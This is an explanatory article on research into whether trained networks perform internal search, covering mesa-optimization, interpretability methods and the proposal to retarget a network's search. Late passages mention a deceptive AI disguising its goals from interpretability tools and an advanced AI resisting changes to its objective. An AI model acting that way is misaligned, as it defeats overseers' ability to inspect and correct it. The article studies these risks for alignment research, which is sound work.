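# Searching for learned search and planning inside trained neural networks

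## What counts as search or planning inside a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as a move, by passing it through layers of arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs score well. The people who run the procedure choose the score but not the method the network uses to achieve it. So when a trained network plays strong chess, or solves a puzzle that takes dozens of moves, it is an open question what kind of computation produced each move. The network may apply rules of thumb that match the present position to patterns that did well in training, or it may work out what would follow from several moves and compare the results. Since about 2022, researchers have been looking inside trained networks to find out which they do.

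A two-step choice shows the difference between a greedy heuristic and a search. Move A gives 3 points immediately and 0 on the next step, while move B gives 0 immediately and 5 on the next step. A greedy heuristic compares only the immediate points and takes A. A search follows both moves to the end, adds up the points for each (3 + 0 = 3 for A, 0 + 5 = 5 for B) and takes B.

The answer B does not show how a network chose it. Training on thousands of similar positions could have taught it the rule "take B when the board looks like this", which gives the right answer without adding up payoffs. An experimenter could lower the later payoff from 5 to 2 and check whether the network switches to A. A switch would be some evidence that the network adds up payoffs, but a network with a longer list of rules would switch too.

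### The mesa-optimizer hypothesis

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what would follow if training produced a network that itself searches. They define an optimizer by its internal process, as a system that searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap's designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm.

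Training is an optimizer in this sense. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, searches through possible weights by adjusting them in whichever direction improves the score. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer* and its score the *base objective*. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (they give "mesa" as Greek for "below"), and the objective it searches with is its *mesa-objective*. The term describes the algorithm that the whole network runs, not a smaller agent inside it.

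Why might the two objectives differ? Because training scores what the network does and never inspects what it is searching for. Hubinger and colleagues write this as a pair of nested maximizations, on the simplifying assumption that the network always finds the best policy under its own mesa-objective:

chosen θ = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, π_θ is the policy (the rule from situations to actions) that the network follows with those weights, and E is an expected value. Training selects weights only by how well their policy scores on the base objective O_base. The mesa-objective O_mesa enters only in the inner step, so all mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

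Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may still go to the doors, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. They call the second outcome *pseudo-alignment*. It is worrying because the agent's ability carries over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

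More varied training data would separate doors from redness, but data alone may not be enough. In another of their examples, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light behave identically. The timing of the reward indicates that the lamp is what matters, but selecting networks by their outputs doesn't use that information.

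Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour proxies somewhat, because proxies save computation. They illustrate this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on genes, but humans care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about its genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a lecture text, extends the idea beyond agents that learn from reward to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word.

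In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave theoretical considerations instead of examples, and they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer, since interpretability was limited and the term had no precise general definition. Still, a definition based on internal structure can be tested, at least in principle, by examining the network. They asked for interpretability methods that would determine whether a system is optimizing, and for what.

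*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* lists finding evidence for or against threat models as one reason to study networks' internals. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) proposed working out what properties a learned search should have, turning those into hypotheses, and testing them on networks trained on mazes or chess, where search ought to be useful. The definition of search is still disputed. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts a messy stack of search-like heuristics with no distinct search module.

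### Heuristics, look-ahead, planning and search

These words overlap in ordinary use, and a good deal of apparent disagreement about what networks do comes from that.

A *heuristic* picks an action from features of the present situation without working out what would happen next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them from the positions of the pieces alone. Heuristics can be numerous and very refined, so a network that plays well may still be using them.

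*Look-ahead* means computing future actions or states and using them to choose the present action. It can consider just one sequence of them. In the two-step choice, a process might compute that B leads to a payoff of 5 and take B because that is good enough, without ever computing A's total. B is the right answer here, but the process would have taken B even if A's total had been 9.

A *plan* is a sequence of intended future actions, and *planning* is forming plans, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on the result. This definition follows *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Earlier definitions assumed that a planner consults an explicit model of its environment. The Sokoban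 agent is *model-free*, meaning it learned from reward without a built-in model or planner, so they dropped that requirement and asked only that the agent predict consequences in some way. They would count the agent avoiding bad plans or improving them as evidence of evaluation.

*Search* means generating several candidate plans or answers, evaluating them and selecting the best. An agent plans if it drafts a route, detects that the route leaves a box stuck, and repairs it, even if it never compares two routes. NicholasKees and janus count two human-written programs as unambiguous cases of search: Monte Carlo tree search and A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

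Monte Carlo tree search starts from the current position and tries a move, then a reply, and so on, growing a tree of continuations. It estimates how good the position at the end of each branch is and passes those estimates back towards the root. It spends more effort on promising branches, and finally plays the move that has come out best. In engines such as Leela Chess Zero, the network supplies suggested moves and position estimates, and the program around it compares the options. This is *external search*, which can be found by reading the source code, without interpretability.

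*Internal search* would take place in the network's own activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To look for it, Jenner and colleagues set Leela's tree search aside and kept only the network that proposes moves. This network takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move in a single forward pass (one run from input to output). It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network itself produces that strength, though it could be using heuristics rather than search. A language model that writes out several options and weighs them in its text is doing external search, because the candidates are there rather than in the activations.

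### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

Four methods supply most of the evidence. A hypothetical small network can illustrate how they work. It takes as input a board on which the two-step choice arises, and outputs a probability for A and for B. The board determines the reward for each move, but the reward after B takes some calculation.

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. Here the experimenter would record the activations on several thousand boards, label each board with the reward from B on the next step, and train the probe to predict the label. The probe is often linear, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. Its results still need to be compared with a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the puzzle to see how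 much the agent's own processing had added. Jenner and colleagues repeated theirs on a copy of the chess network with random weights. The probe for the square where a piece lands two moves later scored 15% on that copy and 92% on the trained network.

Even a probe that beats its baselines shows only that the information is present. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives two reasons the network might not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect downstream. Or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the fact. If B has a high payoff mostly on boards with few pieces, a probe for "B pays 5" may be detecting the number of pieces. NicholasKees and janus raise the same doubt about probes that seemed to read "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero. *Path Channels and Plan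 Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that this happened with earlier probes on a Sokoban network, which put some of their weight on parts of the network that were only spuriously correlated with its plan.

*Activation patching* tests use directly. It replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input and measures how much the output changes. The experimenter prepares two boards that differ in one detail, so that B leads to 5 on the first and to 1 on the second, with the immediate payoffs unchanged. Suppose the network picks B on the first board and A on the second. The experimenter now runs the first board again but, at one point in the network, inserts the value recorded from the second. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with M a measure of performance such as the log odds of the correct move, the effect is

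effect = M(ordinary run) − M(patched run)

If the probability of B falls from 90% to 20%, the choice depended on information in this activation about how the boards differ. These boards differ only in what happens later, so a greedy heuristic would treat them alike. If they also differed in immediate payoffs, the same drop would not be evidence of look-ahead.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If zeroing the suspected component makes the imaginary network choose A instead, the network needed that component to choose B. Barez and colleagues advise comparing the damage with that from ablating random components of the same size, since removing any part of a network may impair its performance. They also describe the reverse test of disrupting everything except the suspected components to see whether the behaviour survives. A null result is hard to interpret.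 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that later components can partly compensate for a missing one, so a component that matters in normal running may seem dispensable when removed.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations to change behaviour in a predicted direction. A common method is to take the average activation on boards where B leads to 5 and subtract the average on boards where it leads to 1. Adding some multiple of this difference on a board where B leads to 1 should make the network pick B, even though B is a bad choice there. If it does, that is evidence that the direction influences the choice, but weaker evidence about how. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

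### Five claims of increasing strength

"The network plans" can mean several things, and people often cite evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. The five claims below apply similar distinctions to search, in an order chosen for this reference.

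1. **The network represents future actions.** While the imaginary network is still choosing between A and B, its activations already carry the move it will make next. A probe that beats sensible baselines on fresh examples is enough.

2. **Those representations drive its choice.** This takes an intervention: patching, ablating or steering the representation has to change the present move in the way the hypothesis predicts. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make a claim of this kind for a representation that predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. The result may hold in some situations only. A chess network can look ahead correctly and still play a different move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues, when learned priors override the look-ahead.

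3. **It compares alternative plans.** An experimenter would have to find at least two candidates for the same decision, including one that the network goes on to reject, and show that the choice depends on both. Raising the internal estimate for A from 3 to 6, with B untouched, should flip the choice to A. Jenner and colleagues say plainly that they followed a single line of play and did not test for comparison. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that Leela's network considers more than one sequence of moves.

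4. **It compares them by an objective represented inside it.** Here the experimenter needs to locate the quantity that ranks the plans, check that it tracks their worth across many different situations, and show that editing it changes the ranking. A consistent preference does not suffice, since a network can prefer short routes merely because its planning process reaches them first, with no stored value for length. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a preference of just this implicit kind in a Sokoban network, while also reporting a learned value function there and calling the network a mesa-optimizer.

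5. **Swapping that objective for another redirects the search.** Suppose someone edits the imaginary network's objective from "most points" to "fewest points". It should now take A on the original board, and it should also make the right choice on new boards with other payoffs, using the same machinery as before. Pushing the network towards one particular move would not count. Changing a network's goal in this way goes by the name of *retargeting*.

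A network that satisfies claims 3 and 4 is a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. Claim 5 goes beyond their definition, because a network could search with an objective too entangled with the rest of its computation to replace cleanly. None of the five claims establishes whether the network's objective matches the training objective. To find out, an experimenter has to read the network's objective itself or test the network where the two objectives favor different behavior, as in the maze with blue doors.

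## Arguments over whether training produces search and whether it could be recognised

Which of the five claims a network satisfies depends on what training tends to build. People argued about this before they had many experiments, and their arguments still matter because they lead to different expectations about what experimenters will find.

### Why training might favour search

The oldest argument that training produces search is about compression. Suppose a network trains on one long maze. It could store the route turn by turn, or it could store a procedure that finds a path through any maze. If the maze is long enough, the procedure takes less space. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour compact solutions, and therefore networks that compute their responses instead of storing them.

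They also had a rough model of why varied tasks would help. Training can do only so much selecting, an amount P measured in bits, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities. It can put this into rules for particular situations, or into building a search that does x bits of selecting every time the network runs. Building the search costs f(x). If there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy, the selection behind any one decision is

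(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this largest. Say that one more bit of search costs 50 bits of training. Spread over 10 situations, those 50 bits would have bought 5 bits of tailored rules for each, so rules win. Spread over 1,000 situations they would have bought 0.05 bits each, and search wins. A lot hangs on the assumption that no rule helps in two situations. If the 1,000 situations fall into 10 groups that each share a rule, N is effectively 10 and rules win again. Much chess knowledge is of this shareable kind.

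Decent evidence supports a weaker premise, that varied training tasks push networks from memorised answers towards general procedures. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. A network can memorise the training urns and work out which one is in use, or it can count the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Networks trained on few urns behaved like memorisers, and those trained on many behaved like counters. With an intermediate number of urns, networks behaved like counters at first and became memorisers with longer training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical diversity of tasks, networks never switch to memorising. But counting balls does not involve generating and comparing plans, so variety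 can reward a general procedure without rewarding search.

John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) gave reasons in *What's General-Purpose Search* to expect the general procedure to be a search. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento helps with finding one from Los Angeles to Seattle, and the same route-finder can do both if the endpoints are inputs. A route-finder hard-wired to Seattle could not help with its own subproblems, so a compact network would have one route-finder that accepts any endpoints.

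Search also needs heuristics to be fast, but Wentworth argues that a general method can generate them, so they don't require a long list of special rules. *Relaxation* drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the full one. For example, if the walls of a maze are ignored, the shortest path is a straight line, so a search can start with the directions that shorten the straight-line distance to the exit. This heuristic works for any start and finish in the maze. In a comment, Thane Ruthenis added that the world keeps presenting situations that nobody could have memorised a response to, and that this selects directly for generality where failure is fatal. Wentworth agreed that he had left this out of the original argument.

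If Wentworth is right, a network that handles many goals in one environment should contain a planning procedure shared across those goals, and damaging that procedure should hurt performance on all of them. Finding separate circuits for different goals would count against the argument.

### The cost of searching in a single pass

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, attacks the compression argument by pointing out that short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, may be the shortest sorting program. Human programmers like short programs because short code saves them time. Gradient descent instead tunes a computation of fixed size, so any computation used for search is unavailable for better heuristics.

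Vendrov imagines a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both sides, means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 lines. The network has enough computation for about 6,000 multiply-adds per line, but slightly less than one bit of memory per line. A conventional program avoids storing all the lines by examining them one after another and keeping the best so far, but that takes hundreds of thousands of sequential steps, so this network cannot enumerate every line in its 50.

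Loops can also require a very large network. A program that tries every whole number k up to n^0.7 and keeps the one for which k² leaves the largest remainder on division by n is only a few lines long. For n of about a billion, it tries about two million candidates, and a simple feedforward network, which uses each weight once per pass, needs separate machinery for each. A transformer does better because it applies the same weights at every position of its input and so can run copies side by side, but it still cannot feed a layer's result back into that layer within a pass. NicholasKees and janus point out that if a search uses an evaluation function at several depths, training has to learn that function separately for each depth.

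Wentworth replied that hardly anyone uses "search" to mean enumeration, and that A* and gradient descent are both searches that get most of their efficiency from something else. Vendrov answered that these methods still evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, and that Wentworth's definition would also count Gauss-Jordan elimination as search, though it solves a set of equations directly without trying any candidate solutions. But Vendrov conceded that general ways of generating heuristics, such as relaxation, were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside networks. Vendrov thought the recursion argument applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse their weights from one step to the next.

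Nobody in the exchange had a measurement that would settle whether training favours short descriptions. Vendrov thinks it favours small weights, a different kind of simplicity. If compact policies dominated, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance collapses after roughly a halving. Lucius Bushnaq objected that a network with half its directions of variation free is already easy to reach by training, and that those directions need not correspond to individual weights that one could delete. Bushnaq also suspected that the two kinds of simplicity are nearly equivalent.

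Vendrov had made an exception from the start for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomised mazes. One way to test this is to train the same kind of network on data with and without shortcuts. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) came close to doing so. Its transformers received a graph, written as a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path. Ordinary random graphs rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on deeper problems, while one trained on graphs designed to defeat shortcuts solved nearly every problem. This fits Vendrov's exception, but the first network had also seen very few deep problems, so a preference for heuristics is only part of the explanation.

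The successful network learned to get round the limit on serial steps by keeping a set of reachable points for every point at once. Each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is in the set for point 1, and point 5 is in the set for point 3, the next layer adds point 5 to the set for point 1. The reach can therefore double with each layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of 3 or more, can implement a policy that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 129 steps for ten layers. A network with few layers can thus look many steps ahead, but this method relies on having every point of the graph in the input. In chess the network would have to construct the future positions itself, and the 810,000 lines would be as much of an obstacle as before.

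Gradient descent also may not find everything a transformer can compute. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, hypothesised that the architecture is biased towards learning an optimization process that runs within the forward pass. But Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found that planning, at least, is hard to learn. They used graphs in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. The model is given the end of one branch and has to name that branch's first point. Nothing near the centre indicates which branch is correct, so the model has to trace the whole branch.

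Each trained model learned from problems of a single depth, with only the final answer as feedback. A small transformer learned to solve three-step problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version), which Xu and colleagues could prompt with examples but not train, reached seven. Language models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never beat guessing, yet some trained on shallower problems could solve problems of those depths. Training on the deep problems therefore failed to produce a procedure that the networks could carry out, probably because a partly learned procedure does not improve the final answer. Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow problems with deep ones, which lets training build up the procedure gradually.

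This supports Vendrov's conclusion, but for a different reason. Search may be hard to reach through small improvements even when a network has enough compute for it. This also concerns a weaker ability than search, since the small transformer's attention suggested that it traces back from the target along one branch, which means it looks ahead without comparing plans.

### What a learned search might look like

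In the comments on Vendrov's post, Vendrov guessed that AlphaZero's move-proposing network does no search of its own when run without the tree search. Another commenter thought the network was probably the clearest example of search in any system of the time, but neither had looked inside it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites a rating of 3055 for the related AlphaGo Zero without tree search, above the best human players, but concedes that playing strength does not settle whether the network searches.

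Inspecting a network's internals may also fail to show whether it searches, if the experimenter expects a list of moves with scores. NicholasKees and janus draw an analogy with human chess players. Masters remember real positions much better than novices because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units, and the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. A learned search could likewise represent its candidates as compressed concepts. A probe for "knight to f5" might then find nothing while the network compares "break the pin" with "defend the pinned piece".

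Using constraints is another way to search without listing moves. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, the opponent is threatening the queen, and only 4 moves deal with the threat. Noticing the threat cuts the options from 30 to 4, which is about 2.9 bits of selection. Choosing among the 4 takes another 2 bits. More than half of the selection therefore happens before the player compares any moves, and an experimenter looking for a score for each of the 30 moves would find none for 26 of them.

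Both possibilities can be tested. If the network uses the threat as a constraint, erasing the representation of the threat should make it consider the 26 moves again. If it searches in compressed concepts that resemble the masters', it should play worse on random boards, and editing the concept of a pin should change its choice in positions that look quite different. If these edits do nothing and only edits to particular moves matter, it is more plausible that the network searches a plain list of candidates or does not search at all.

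Without predictions of this sort, the argument can fit any result, because one can always say that the candidates were in some other format. NicholasKees and janus acknowledge that a negative result from a probe only rules out the format the probe could read. They also mention, as an encouraging sign, that transformers often seem to arrive at a candidate answer in their early layers and refine it in later ones, so some candidates may be in the same terms as the output.

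### Whether search is a separable part

Wentworth thought it fairly likely that trained systems would contain a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective as input. NicholasKees and janus suggest that training might produce modules because a change inside one leaves the rest of the network working, whereas most changes to the weights break something when every part depends on every other.

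By contrast, *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting feedforward networks to learn search. It compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and must rely on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. The move resembles the result of a search although no search takes place. A network that used each layer for one step of Monte Carlo tree search would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. Networks can also pack several computations into the same activations, so reserving space for one clean procedure would be wasteful. The argument explicitly excludes architectures with more recurrence, so the Sokoban agent is not a fair test of it.

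*Clarifying mesa-optimization* does commit itself to predictions. A general model such as GPT-3 should use different circuits to suggest chess moves and Go moves, even though one search algorithm could handle both. An experimenter could check how far the circuits overlap, and a large shared planning component would favour Wentworth. Another prediction concerns the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. The standard exact method takes the items one at a time and updates a table of the best value for each capacity:

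best(i, c) = max[ best(i−1, c), vᵢ + best(i−1, c − wᵢ) ]

Here vᵢ and wᵢ are the value and weight of item i, and c is the capacity; an item heavier than c leaves the entry unchanged. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that networks will not rediscover this method. The method can update all the entries for one item at once, so a network with a layer or two per item would have enough layers to run it. Finding the table in a network's activations would refute the prediction.

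*Clarifying mesa-optimization* did not expect networks to apply one procedure over and over. The graph-search networks of Saparov and colleagues are some evidence against this view, since they perform the same merging step in layer after layer, but they are small and trained only on graph search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also doubts that findings about search in toy models will carry over to larger ones, where the heuristics are likely to be messier and more varied.

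### Whether to look for search at all

Rubi Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to define search in a way that would cover every kind, and came to doubt the whole programme of looking for it. A search may run over actions, outcomes, or points in between, such as the chokepoints of a maze. It may generate options and discard the bad ones, repeatedly modify a single option as gradient descent does, or start with every option and discard half at each step. Even a thermostat arguably searches over "up" and "down". Hudson calls a definition broad enough to cover all of these useless, because it gives an experimenter nothing to look for, but a narrow definition could miss whatever the network does.

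Hudson suggests looking for smaller pieces, such as the options under consideration or single substeps like evaluating, comparing and eliminating. These are easier to define, but they can be hard to tell apart. For example, merging two options into one has the same effect as modifying the first and eliminating the second. Even a complete record of the options at each stage may therefore not be enough to determine which procedure is being used or how it would behave in new situations.

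The lack of a definition is less damaging than Hudson suggests, because an experimenter can test the third claim, that a network compares alternative plans, without defining search in full. Hudson's other worry is harder to answer. Researchers look for search largely to identify the network's goal and perhaps change it, but Hudson expects many learned searches to have no consistent objective, only a series of heuristics that approximate the steps of a search. Finding such a search would not reveal a goal. An objective of the kind the fourth claim requires would be evidence against this expectation, and the learned value function in the Sokoban network is a candidate.

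## The proposal to find a network's search and change its target

If a trained network searches using an objective represented inside it, someone who found that objective might be able to replace it. John Wentworth proposed this as an approach to alignment in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, and called it "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal depends on the strongest of the five claims, that replacing the objective redirects the whole search.

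Wentworth assumes some version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that different systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. A capable AI would then have an internal concept for something people might want it to aim at, such as human values, what its user intends, or *corrigibility* (roughly, accepting correction by humans). Wentworth also assumes that training produces general-purpose search. If both assumptions hold, an engineer would locate the concept and the search, then set the search's goal input to that concept.

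Wentworth was reacting to people who would describe an elaborate scheme for training a safe AI and then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argued that with tools that good, one could skip the scheme and write the objective in directly. This would eliminate the *inner alignment problem*, the difficulty of getting a network's own objective to match the intended one. In his view, most other proposals only move this problem from one black box to another.

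Retargeting would not solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing an objective that is good to pursue. Wentworth did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thought the engineer would probably have to build the target from the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. The engineer would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming, so that a misaligned AI did not develop first.

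### A route planner and a chess engine

A route planner is the easy case. Suppose it uses A*, which keeps a list of partly explored routes and always extends the one with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach point n, and h(n) is the straight-line distance from n to the destination. Two crossroads, P and Q, are each 2 km from the start. P is 3 km from the station and 6 km from the hospital, while Q is 5 km from the station and 3 km from the hospital. With the station as the destination, P scores 5 and Q scores 7, so the planner explores P first. With the hospital as the destination, the scores become 8 and 5, and it explores Q first. Nothing else needs editing, because the planner computes h afresh from whatever destination it receives.

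Now suppose the programmer had saved time by replacing h with a stored table of distances to the station. If the destination then changed, the table would still favour P. The planner might eventually reach the hospital, but only after exploring many of the roads around the station.

Strong chess engines use many shortcuts that depend on the goal of winning. In a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Mark Xu considered retargeting the engine Stockfish from winning to maximising its number of pawns. The search could serve either goal, but the heuristics that speed it up estimate whether a move is likely to win, and Stockfish's endgame tables would have to be recomputed for the new goal.

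Xu expects such heuristics to multiply a search's speed. For example, one might cut 30 legal moves to the 5 most likely to win. An engine looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, then examines 5⁴ = 625 lines instead of 30⁴ = 810,000. If someone changes only the final criterion, the engine picks the line with the most pawns from the 625 that the old heuristic selected for winning. It never considers a line that keeps every pawn but does nothing to win. If someone also removes the heuristic, the engine examines all 810,000 lines and takes about 1,300 times as long.

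### Whether the rest of the search would follow the new goal

Wentworth answered Xu that AIs this specialised would not be generally capable, and that generally capable AIs carry most of the risk. Xu replied that a generally capable AI can still be much better at some tasks than others. Humans, for example, could in theory devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are much better at pursuing status. An AI retargeted at human values might pursue them just as clumsily, and lose out to AIs still pursuing goals that suit their heuristics. Another commenter expected less competition. If the tools could retarget every relevant AI, there would be no unmodified competitors, and all the AIs could pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

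Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a similar problem about A*. An engineer would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and Shah could not see where the new heuristic would come from. Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate one for any destination, as it does with the route planner's straight-line distance. He also expected many hard-coded heuristics to concern the environment rather than the goal, just as knowing which bridges are closed helps with every journey in the town. How much of its speed a network would keep after retargeting therefore depends on how many of its heuristics are of this kind, and neither Shah nor Wentworth had a measurement of that.

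Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole system is a search with a single fixed objective. Because it only ever serves one goal, we should expect gradient descent to fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. In the second, the system calls a search subroutine on problems that another part of the system chooses. Shah asked whether the proposal was to replace that part with a fixed concept of human values and, if doing so would not cripple the system, why training had not already put a fixed concept of reward there.

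Wentworth had in mind the subroutine design, in which the search calls itself on subproblems. The engineer would retarget only the outermost call. In the route planner, that call's goal would be "get to the hospital", and the search could still call itself with "get to the bridge" as a subgoal. Shah accepted that a learned program could have this structure and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search. Recursion explains why the inner calls should accept many goals, but the outermost goal may stay the same throughout training, so heuristics specific to it could still develop at the top level.

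Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult human's search. Shah doubted it, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, and pointed to a colleague whose jobs over a couple of years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He admitted that most people act out of habit most of the time. The colleague's flexibility is good evidence that people can take on new subgoals, but weaker evidence that anyone could replace what a person ultimately wants.

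Changing the prompt is also an easy way to give a language model a new task. This can redirect a search that the model carries out in writing, but it relies on the model pursuing the goal it is given. Retargeting is meant for cases where the model might not do so.

Shah's other argument was about which plans a system considers. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, but it might compare ten, or even a million. Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of selection, and picking the best of a million supplies only 20 of them. The process that proposes the million plans has to supply the other 312. If that process keeps proposing plans that suit the old goal, a network with a new final criterion can only choose the least bad of them.

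Another commenter agreed that the result on any large problem depends mostly on which plans are proposed, but thought the final comparison still worth having. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 plans is on average about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. That helps little if the typical plan is useless for the new goal. Wentworth's position avoids this problem only if the part that proposes plans also takes the goal as an input. An experimenter could check this by editing the goal and seeing whether the candidates change, as well as the final choice. If the candidates stay the same, Shah is right about that network.

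### Partial tools, hidden goals and vague concepts

Shah also preferred the elaborate schemes because they can still help somewhat when interpretability is poor. In *debate*, for instance, two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. Even if interpretability tools can only show whether particular neurons are active, one debater could use them to point out that the other is thinking about synthesising pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because an engineer who has found the right concept but not the search has nothing to connect the concept to.

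Wentworth agreed that this was one of the cruxes. His post argues that if its assumptions are false, many elaborate schemes would also face problems, and an AI without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. But this does not address the case where the search exists and the tools find only half of it. Shah's argument is stronger on this point if partial interpretability makes debate safer, which Shah acknowledged was open to dispute.

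Tools that can read a search's target but not change it could still be useful. A commenter suggested that developers could restart training with different settings until the network had the right target, perhaps stopping each run as soon as a stable target appeared. This would be expensive, and it would select for networks whose targets the tool reports as right, including any that it misreads.

Misreading is even more likely if the system is trying to cause it. Another commenter objected that a deceptive AI would disguise its goals, so retargeting needs tools that such an AI cannot fool. The reply proposed running the tools more or less continuously from the start of training, to catch the goal as it forms and before the system can hide it. This fits Wentworth's expectation that retargeting would have to happen during training. A further comment described another advantage of acting early,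 which is that a sufficiently advanced AI would resist changes to its objective and so protect a good target once it had one, but the same resistance would also protect a slightly wrong target.

Even a network that is not deceptive may lack a concept precise enough to use as a target. Alignment researchers call this the *pointer resolution problem*. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training task requires. In the mazes where every door was red, a network might learn a single concept covering both doors and red things. An engineer who set this concept as the search's target, meaning "door", would see the right behaviour in every familiar maze. As the network encountered blue doors and other red objects, the concept could narrow to either doors or red things, and the retargeting would not determine which.

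One possible remedy is to reward the network throughout training for having the intended target, so that it refines the concept as it learns. The developers would then need a good specification of the target from the start, because a poor one would teach the network the wrong concept. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values". He also wanted the AI to be competent enough to handle changes in its concepts, since otherwise the target might stop being coherent.

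Problems with concepts are also why Wentworth has not gone straight to retargeting. In *The Plan* (2023), he considers retargeting with a technique like ROME, which edits a fact stored in a language model by making a small change to its weights. For example, ROME can make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. Wentworth expects this approach to fail because the components it edits usually mix several concepts. He thinks researchers choose units such as neurons or directions because they are easy to measure, when they should discover which units the network uses. He has therefore worked mainly on a theory of abstraction. His end-of-year update, *The Plan* (2025), still has "Retarget the Search" as the last step.

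### Attempts to carry it out

Others have tried more directly, on small agents. *Trying to isolate objectives* describes an early effort to find the structure that holds a reinforcement-learning model's objective, though its author later considered much of the approach poorly thought out.

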